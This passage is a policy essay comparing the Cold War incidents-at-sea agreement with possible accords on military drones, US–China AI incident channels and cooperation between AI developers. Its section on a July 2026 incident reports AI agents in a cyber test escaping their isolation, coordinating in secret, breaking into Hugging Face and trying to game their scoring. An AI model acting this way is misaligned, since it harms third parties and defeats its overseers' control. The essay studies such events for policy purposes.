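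In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used INCSEA as his example. Little research has been done on the idea. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and the charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed. One participant thought the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had before.

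### Shugart's plan for the United States and China

Shugart's report proposes a sequence of steps over the next five to fifteen years, with the more ambitious measures last. The United States would first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and six other countries would make similar declarations about CUES. Washington and Beijing would then add a few words to their 2014 and 2015 memoranda to cover uncrewed craft.

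| Measure | Who would have to act | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the existing rules of conduct to uncrewed craft | The United States and its allies first, then China | Position, speed, lights and everyday behaviour |
| Provide radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft | Both sides | Whether anyone answers |
| Avoid blinding sensors or jamming control links | Both sides, including crewed ships and aircraft | The loss of a signal, though not always its cause |
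| Announce that a craft is out of control | The side that has lost control of it | The announcement, and how the craft moves |
| Operate uncrewed craft unarmed in certain areas during a crisis | Either side or both | Weapons, on craft that carry them visibly |
| Keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft | Both sides | Very little |

Shugart wants the rules to cover only what others can see, because the two governments distrust each other and would suspect cheating on anything hidden. He therefore advises against rules that depend on whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled, or on how it is programmed to respond to an attack. This is good advice, and it is also a reason not to mark machines by their level of autonomy.

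His nuclear measure doesn't follow it. He says outsiders cannot readily verify whether an uncrewed craft carries nuclear weapons, yet the nuclear measure is the only one that neither side could suspend. An expert he interviewed pointed out that American policy is not to discuss whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons. The measure may still be worth having as a promise, since neither side would lose much by making it.

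Under Shugart's proposal, either government could exempt its uncrewed craft from all the other measures at any time, for as long as it liked. INCSEA requires six months' notice to leave. Shugart's more flexible terms would make an agreement easier to sign, but also easier to abandon when it was needed. He expects little from his measures in a serious crisis, partly because scenario exercises suggested they might be ineffective then.

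### With nobody on the bridge

INCSEA assumes that someone on board can read a signal and answer it. The operator of a remotely piloted craft could do this from a distance if the craft has suitable cameras and radios and the link works. Shugart notes that uncrewed craft may not be able to communicate on the usual frequencies. If a drone does not reply, a nearby captain cannot tell whether it received the message.

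Signalling is probably the easiest problem to solve, because software can handle the navies' coded signals more easily than conversation on a bad radio channel. An uncrewed ship could broadcast or acknowledge the signal for a turn in digital form. The collision regulations would need more work, because they also cover lights, shapes, sound signals, distress signals and the duties of a ship's master.

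Intent is much harder to communicate when a craft is autonomous. When a gunner aimed at another ship in the 1960s, the other crew had to decide whether he was bluffing. If an autonomous craft does the same, the crew must also decide whether any human intended it to. Horowitz and Scharre point out that this doubt remains even when the machine works as designed. Better software would therefore reduce malfunctions, but the other side still couldn't tell which actions were deliberate. Horowitz thinks that after a real malfunction, it would be difficult to convince a rival that software had caused an accident.

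A government may also be unable to stop its own machine. In October 1973 Moscow ordered its ships to stop aiming at the Americans, and they obeyed, at least briefly. An autonomous craft that has lost contact cannot receive such an order. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human forces have had this problem too. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812 after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

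It is also less clear who should answer for a violation. Under INCSEA, a complaint reaches the headquarters that decides a captain's next job, which gives captains a reason to comply. That could still work for a remote operator. It would not work for an autonomous craft, but headquarters can change the software on every craft of that type. Annual reviews might therefore correct machines more reliably than they corrected pilots, if headquarters were willing to make the changes.

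Admitting fault would be riskier with autonomous systems, however. A Soviet admiral did not have to reveal anything technical to tell the Americans that he would punish a pilot, but an admiral who explains why a drone turned the wrong way may be telling a rival how to make it happen again. Horowitz expects the United States in particular to be cautious about disclosures that reveal its capabilities or help China make its own systems more reliable. Shugart adds that a rival might harass an uncrewed craft to learn how it responds. Some incidents would then be intelligence operations, which neither side would want to discuss frankly.

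The victim of an incident may not know where to send the complaint, because many countries buy the same drones and private companies operate some craft for governments. Saildrone, for example, has run uncrewed vessels under contract for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

### Does a lost machine lower the stakes?

The Reaper collision killed nobody and did not lead to fighting between Russia and the United States. If the American EP-3 that collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001 had been a drone, China would have had no crew to detain, though the Chinese pilot would still have died. Shugart thinks uncrewed craft could act as a "pressure-release valve" in a crisis, because governments can lose or destroy them without the anger that follows a death.

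There is a little evidence for this from Ukraine, where the reported use of autonomous weapons does not seem to have caused more escalation than remotely piloted drones have, according to Lawfare. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so their experience is weak evidence of how two countries at peace would react.

Shugart also recognises the drawback that governments may take more risks with machines and against them. A Russian commander reluctant to kill an American crew might approve a close pass at a drone. Many encounters will still have a person on one side. A pilot who collides with a drone can die just as easily as one who hits a crewed aircraft, and a destroyer's captain has to decide whether an approaching drone is about to attack his crew.

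Autonomous systems would most likely lead to more incidents, but each one would be less likely to start a war. Governments would therefore see less need for an agreement. Fear of escalation was probably the strongest motive for INCSEA, and a government that expects to lose only machines has less reason to fear escalation.

### What governments have agreed by late 2026

Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which Horowitz describes as the start of building shared norms. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither the declaration nor the agreement sets rules for how an uncrewed craft should behave near a foreign ship.

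Civilian bodies are already working on rules for autonomous craft. As of early 2024, the International Maritime Organization planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028, according to Shugart's report. Its aviation counterpart is working on a model framework for uncrewed aircraft. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* cites that framework as a reason to think the time is right for an autonomous incidents agreement. Navies could borrow from such rules, as INCSEA borrowed from the collision regulations. But the collision regulations did not stop warships from harassing each other in the 1960s, and rules for civilian drones would probably not stop harassment either.

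The most prominent agreement is a non-binding text on lethal autonomous weapons, reached in Geneva in September 2026 after three years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It sets out elements that a future agreement might contain. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had accepted the text, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

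The draft's definition covers weapon systems that can find, choose and attack targets with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. The lawyer Aurel Sari thinks it may be broad enough to include even sensors that could feed data to such a weapon (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An unarmed surveillance drone might then count as part of a weapon system, but the text would not limit how close it could fly to a destroyer. In a paper on the draft, the Red Cross called the definition the foundation for all the provisions that follow and wanted states not to weaken it (ICRC, 2026). Those provisions are about attacks on targets.

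Turkey put a narrow reading of the text on record before it was adopted. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text created no new legal obligations and did not rule out autonomous functions for "self-protection and navigation" within limits that a human had authorised. Turkey was speaking only for itself, but those functions matter most when two craft meet, so an agreement on encounters would have to regulate functions that Turkey wanted to leave alone.

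The Geneva text would not have applied to the Black Sea collision, because a human was flying each aircraft. It is also not close to becoming a treaty. Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that a conference in November could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

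Rules for encounters are more likely to come from talks between navies. The United States and China resumed their maritime consultations in 2024 and could use them to add uncrewed craft to the existing memoranda, though there is no sign that they have done so.

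## Could state AI agencies run a similar accord?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This is the closest rival governments have come to an INCSEA for AI. The two countries have not yet defined an AI incident, but the term roughly means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does.

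Economic officials negotiated the proposed AI incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They talked for about eight hours, largely about trade, and the Americans proposed the channel. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Lü Ningsi (2026), in *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”*, a commentary for the broadcaster Phoenix, noted that the Americans were advertising the new mechanism while the Chinese confirmed only that a dialogue had taken place.

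China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed on a new round of talks.

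Both sides announced the agreement on 26 September. In the Chinese version, which Xinhua, the state news agency, published as *Urgent* (2026), the two countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and establish a channel for "AI-related incidents". The American version, which Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, provides for a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

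The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", a term most other people use only for AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese announcement still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably harmless as long as everyone remembers that the two terms mean the same thing. Later, though, a government that wanted to keep quiet about an ordinary chatbot's mistake could argue that it had promised to report only incidents with the most advanced systems.

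Officials would need to know much more than this to operate the channel. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), reported that China had not named a body to answer the line. It also reported a disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants equal terms and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. By contrast, INCSEA named the naval attachés as the channel and gave the two navies a year to hold their first review.

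### The exchange due by November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

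Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Back in Washington, Bessent described one result on AI, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, does not mention a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but no other available report confirms it. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

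Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the leaders' own conversation as enough, since the only commitment in the American text was to an "exchange". By early December, neither government had published the result of any working session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In 1972 the naval delegations had a nearly complete text before the leaders met, and the summit pushed them to finish it. The US and Chinese leaders announced an agreement first and left officials to work out what it meant. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, reported that a person involved on the Chinese side said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specifics in November.

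### What kind of agreement it is

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are voluntary confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement.

That makes the channel broadly similar to INCSEA, but INCSEA also binds both governments and prohibits particular acts. The AI channel prohibits nothing, so for now it looks more like the MMCA, the 1998 US–China maritime agreement that set up consultations without rules of conduct.

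Consultations can still be useful. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for regular contact before anything goes badly wrong. INCSEA's history gives this some support. By 1983, the US and Soviet navies had been meeting every year for a decade. When the US Navy protested that year about Soviet harassment during the search for the Korean airliner, the Soviets stopped. But American and Chinese officers had also been meeting before the EP-3 collision in 2001, and those meetings did not help much.

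Huxiu retells a CNN report of an incident that such a channel might have to handle. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the incident. The story appeared two days before Bessent met He, but neither government has connected the two.

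If the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have wanted to tell Beijing within hours that the cause was a software error, much as the Americans hurried to explain the bomber crash beside Essex in 1968. A Soviet destroyer could come and look at the wreckage, which supported the American account, but nobody in Beijing could have checked Washington's explanation by inspecting the chatbot.

### What the other side can see

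INCSEA mostly deals with acts that the victim can see and photograph. A training run, in which a developer builds a model by processing data on thousands of chips, is visible only to the developer. Satellites can find the data centre but cannot show what the model has learned or whether it behaved dangerously in a test.

| Event | What another government can see | What only the owner knows |
|---|---|---|
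| A training run | The building and roughly how much power it uses | What the model can do and how it behaves |
| Publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Nearly everything about that model | Whether the developer has a stronger one |
| Release of a model through a website | Its answers, for anyone who can get access | Internal test results and unreleased versions |
| An AI agent's break-in to a foreign network | The intrusion, if the victim notices it | Whether anyone ordered it |
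| An AI error inside an intelligence service | Nothing, unless forces start to move | Almost everything |

Shared evaluations could make up for some of this. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as help someone break into a computer network. In the simplest arrangement, the agencies would share a test, run it on their own countries' models and keep the results to themselves. Neither would have to trust the other, because both would end up with a better test. Bessent's remarks about exchanging "best practices" suggest something like this.

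Even tests can be sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon partly describes how to make one. The agencies would probably share their easier tests and withhold the most important ones.

Exchanging results would be more useful, but a government that receives a reassuring score cannot tell whether the developer tested its strongest model or whether the agency left out a worse score. It could repeat the test if it had the model. American evaluators can do this with many Chinese models because their developers often publish the weights, and the US government tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the leading American models, which run on their developers' servers. The Americans could therefore check much of what they received, while the Chinese could check very little.

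Incident reports have another weakness. Under INCSEA, the victim usually makes the complaint. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, which relies on the offender to report itself. If a model escaped its test environment and the developer recovered it the same afternoon, a government that kept silent would lose nothing, because the other government would never find out.

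Some AI incidents have an outside victim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, its engineers could have recorded the intrusion, and Beijing would have had a specific incident to complain about. But those records would not have shown why the agents did it. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' reasoning and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored them. A Chinese investigator who saw only the network traffic could easily have concluded that the US government was attacking.

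The same doubt about intent worried captains in the 1960s. The Soviet admiral helped to settle it when he privately admitted his pilot's violation. An American official could do the same by telling Beijing that an intrusion came from a failed test and that the developer had stopped it, and by sharing the addresses the agents had used.

A government could also lie, blaming a runaway agent when its hacking team is caught. Bessent already complains that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. One false excuse would be hard to disprove, but a series of supposed accidents hitting defence contractors would look suspicious at an annual review if someone had kept records. Yuyuan Tantian also stresses records, arguing that without notification there are no cases to study, and so no way to see how the risks are changing.

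An accord limited to cross-border incidents would therefore have much of the visibility that INCSEA relied on, while one that tried to regulate training would have almost none. Shared evaluations would only partly make up for this.

### Exposure and authority

By 1970 each navy was vulnerable to the kind of harassment it inflicted on the other. AI agencies face a roughly similar situation with accidents, because the United States and China both run powerful agents and depend on networks that those agents could damage. Their leading models are also fairly close. Huxiu cites a Stanford report from earlier in 2026 in which the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in about 55 percent of head-to-head comparisons. That ranking measures which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to hacking ability, but it suggests that China has models capable enough to cause serious accidents.

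The country with the stronger models would lose more from disclosure, because it reveals more when it explains what went wrong with one. Retaliation is also less useful than it was at sea. A navy that was harassed could harass the other side back, but a government that suspects its rival of hiding an incident can only respond by hiding its own, which leaves both governments with less information.

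A larger problem is that the agencies do not command the people whose conduct matters. An admiral could order his captains to stop aiming guns, but the American officials who test OpenAI's models cannot give orders to its engineers. An accord between AI agencies about how developers behave would be like two navies promising that merchant ships would steer carefully. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided such a promise in their 1973 protocol, which required them only to inform civilian ships of the safety rules.

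But the agencies could make promises about their own work, such as to pass on a warning within a day, to answer questions about a suspected incident, and to keep what they learn out of trade disputes. Developers might make promises to each other about the rest.

### A code and a definition

Naval officers had the collision regulations and an international code of signals long before they negotiated INCSEA. AI evaluators in the two countries read much of the same research and use many of the same tests, but their governments have no agreed rules on what a careful developer must do. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert system works only after something has gone wrong.

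He is right about the gap, but filling it would be more ambitious than INCSEA, whose drafters could refer to rules that both navies already accepted. The gap also seems unlikely to be filled soon. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

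Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two sides must first agree on what a major risk is, because otherwise they cannot cooperate on anything more complicated. Existing counts show how much definitions can differ. According to Huxiu, Stanford's report counted 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025, while a British research centre counted 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026 alone.

AI agencies may be able to start without a general definition of an incident, since INCSEA never had one. It listed acts that ships and aircraft must avoid, added a vague duty to report "other incidents at sea", and left officers to argue about borderline cases at the annual reviews. AI agencies could begin with a short list, such as an AI agent breaking into a network in the other country, or an AI error that sends military forces towards the other side's ships. The accord could also let either side ask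 about anything else that worried it. The quarrel over thresholds would then matter less, because neither government could use its own definition to keep a subject off the agenda.

Yuyuan Tantian also calls for consequences for governments that fail to report. INCSEA worked without penalties, and insisting on them for AI would probably prevent an accord.

### Keeping the talks private and technical

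INCSEA's reviews worked partly because officers could admit mistakes in private. The US–China AI dialogue has started among cabinet-level politicians, who announce its results at summits. A Chinese vice premier can hardly tell an American Treasury secretary that a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, even if he knows it did.

The way supporters in Washington defend the talks could make candour even harder. Former officials argue that the talks give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This may well be true, and it is a good way to win over sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it good reason to send people who know very little. Vice Admiral Weinel, by contrast, told his delegation in 1973 to take no interest in Soviet secrets.

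American agencies also get most of their information from companies. A developer that reports a near miss to the US government will want to know whether the Chinese government, a competitor or a court will see the report. Unless the agency can give a convincing answer, the developer will tell it as little as possible, and the agency will have little to pass on.

### Which agencies would be the counterparts?

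The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and made it the government's main contact with industry for testing models. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI has people who understand the technology, but the department also told it to look for security problems in foreign models, and it has tested DeepSeek. The Commerce Department also runs the chip export controls, which it tightened three days before Trump met Xi.

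China has no single equivalent. In February 2025 several institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It can speak for researchers but has no authority over companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China does, since public chatbots must register with it, but it also runs internet censorship. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials could therefore raise a chatbot's criticism of the party as an incident in talks with American evaluators.

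The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading American models, also by voluntary agreement with the developers. Britain might be able to host a joint exercise, since it invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The institute would be a poor go-between for anything secret, because American developers would probably stop giving it access if they thought it was passing information to Beijing.

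Britain, the United States, the European Union and several other governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founder. Some members have tested the same models together, which shows that the technical work is possible, but tests among friendly governments are weak evidence that rivals could do it. China could ask to join, but the INCSEA delegations probably benefited from keeping their meetings to two countries.

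For incidents that cross a border, the teams that already respond to cyberattacks may be better counterparts than the evaluators. These are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the United States and the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, in China. Their staff know how to read a victim's records and can call in evaluators when a model's behaviour is in question. Neither agency would have known about the chatbot's mistake over the cargo ship. The two militaries would have to raise cases like that with each other, and in September they agreed to sign their own memorandum on crisis communications.

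Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first while Washington moved slowly. California passed a law in 2025 that gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those reports could provide the kind of records a national agency would need. But California cannot make a binding agreement with China by itself.

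Bessent and He would still have a role, much like Nixon's in 1971, because someone has to give the technical staff permission to talk and decide which subjects are off limits. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research centre, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The public statements do not yet name anyone at the working level for AI.

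### Would rivalry and secrecy defeat it?

The best reason to try an accord of this kind is that it would require little of either country. Neither would have to slow its research, give up chips or open its laboratories to inspection. Both would benefit from being able to find out quickly that an apparent attack was an accident, increasingly so as companies let AI agents do more without supervision. INCSEA began as a similarly small bargain between governments that trusted each other no more than these two do, and it lasted because each navy kept finding it useful.

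But the two navies feared a war, and there is little sign of comparable fear about AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who believes this will think a frank incident report gives away part of that defence. As with a drone that malfunctions, the explanation can help a rival. An account of why a model broke out of a test may reveal what the model can do and how its developer tried to contain it.

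The dialogue is also tied to the trade talks, so a quarrel about tariffs could stop it. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts about how long the present goodwill will survive the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal. In 2022, China suspended its maritime talks with the United States over a visit to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to safety at sea. If the AI dialogue also closed whenever relations were bad, the two governments would not have it when they most needed it.

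Secrecy seems a decisive objection to any accord that requires one agency to describe what happens in training. It is a much weaker objection to a hotline for accidents that the victim has already noticed, because there is less left to hide. The two governments could start with the hotline without settling the harder questions. They would have to take it out of the trade talks and name duty officers at both ends. Those officers could call each other every week, as ships practise the INCSEA signals, and within a few months US officials would know whether anyone in Beijing had permission to answer.

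## Could AI developers run a similar accord?

AI developers have the authority over engineers and machines that AI agencies lack. A manager at OpenAI can stop a test of an OpenAI model within minutes. The largest developers already exchange some safety information, and in autumn 2026 several of them signed public commitments on incidents and oversight. But none of these arrangements yet seems to require a developer to warn another company when the developer's agents have broken into that company's systems.

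### What developers already share

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

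The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the Forum's members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and used what they learned to improve security. The Forum was judging its own programme and gave no numbers. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other leading developers.

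Most of this concerns what outsiders might do to or with a model, whereas an INCSEA complaint concerns what the other side's own crews have done. A developer whose agents escaped from a test could probably share the episode as evidence of a dangerous ability, since the agreement covers models acting autonomously. But the developer would not have to do so, and the victim might not be a member.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of voluntary sharing, which it recommends for near misses, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after a defined event. Under INCSEA, the same officers could handle complaints and hold frank discussions because no regulator could fine either navy for what it admitted.

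Governments as well as companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national leaders and nine companies as signatories, though other accounts count six countries and ten companies. The Call falls short of a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning in general terms, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Call names no contact and sets no deadline. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), which seems fair on incidents. The developers committed more firmly to having ways of shutting down their models,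 including during training and internal use.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also includes protections against unintended access to systems, and Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

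| Arrangement | Companies | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary exchange of information on flaws, threats and dangerous abilities |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Ways to shut models down, and general support for sharing information on incidents |

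Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all three rows, and no Chinese developer appears in any.

### The 2023 workshop

The idea of treating AI developers somewhat like rival armed forces is a few years old. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, with participants from developers, governments, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) includes rules of the road for rival navies among its historical examples. It proposes incident sharing, along with crisis hotlines, joint exercises and the exchange of test data, and says that either developers or governments could carry out the measures.

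The incident-sharing proposal left open what would count as an incident, why a company would report one, and how it could do so without giving away secrets. The Forum's agreement has since settled some of this for its members by listing what they may share and restricting how recipients use it, but it does less to encourage them to report their own mistakes.

Shoker and colleagues were fairly optimistic that secrecy would not prevent cooperation. They argued that safety research is separate from performance research, so companies can work together on safety without helping rivals improve performance. This argument works well for a list of jailbreaks but less well for an account of how a model escaped from a test. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators publish their main findings but withheld some figures as trade secrets.

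### How companies differ from navies

Admitting to a reckless pass is somewhat embarrassing for a navy, but a developer that admits its agents escaped may lose customers to the companies it told. INCSEA also had only two parties, and no third navy could take business from them by ignoring the rules. An AI accord would have to include most of the leading developers, or its members might worry that caution was costing them sales.

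Developers also have less to fear from each other than the two navies did. Each navy could harass the other's ships, so both gained from restraint. Hugging Face had no comparable agents to use in retaliation against OpenAI. Developers are somewhat exposed to each other, since one developer's agents could well break into another's systems. But many victims will be websites and smaller companies that train no advanced models. They resemble the merchant ships that the 1973 protocol to INCSEA protected, except that those ships had the backing of a government with its own warships.

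Companies also cannot commit their governments. Warner signed INCSEA for the President, but nobody at OpenAI or Google has the authority to sign for the United States. The US government could forbid American developers to discuss a model's hacking abilities with foreign developers, and the American companies would have to obey even if their accord required those discussions.

Finally, a developer can be sued over what it discloses. A Soviet admiral who privately blamed his own pilot did not have to worry that the minutes would be used in an American court.

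### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and some lawyers thought even before the autumn that it might prevent developers from agreeing to pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed the problem in June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with verification. Two months earlier, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, had voiced concern about AI companies' "information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

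On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development and improving safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

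The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei had anticipated this difficulty. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, which would have meant a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

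An accord modelled on INCSEA would be much easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow development. If OpenAI tells Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents have broken into its systems, no customer gets a worse service. Regular meetings between competitors are legally riskier, because a discussion of a failed test can easily turn to when the model will be ready for release. The riskiest part would be a joint promise not to run certain tests, since a plaintiff could describe it as an agreement to develop models more slowly. Each company could instead adopt the rule separately, or the government could impose it. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight, though, and cautious company lawyers may advise engineers to stay away from the meetings.

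### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It reduced their safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

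OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages in late May. When agent activity caused a security problem in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and the agents began their attack on 11 July.

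Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents had caused it. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. The next day its staff connected the two attacks. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out.

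### Four clauses

A developers' accord could begin with four short clauses:

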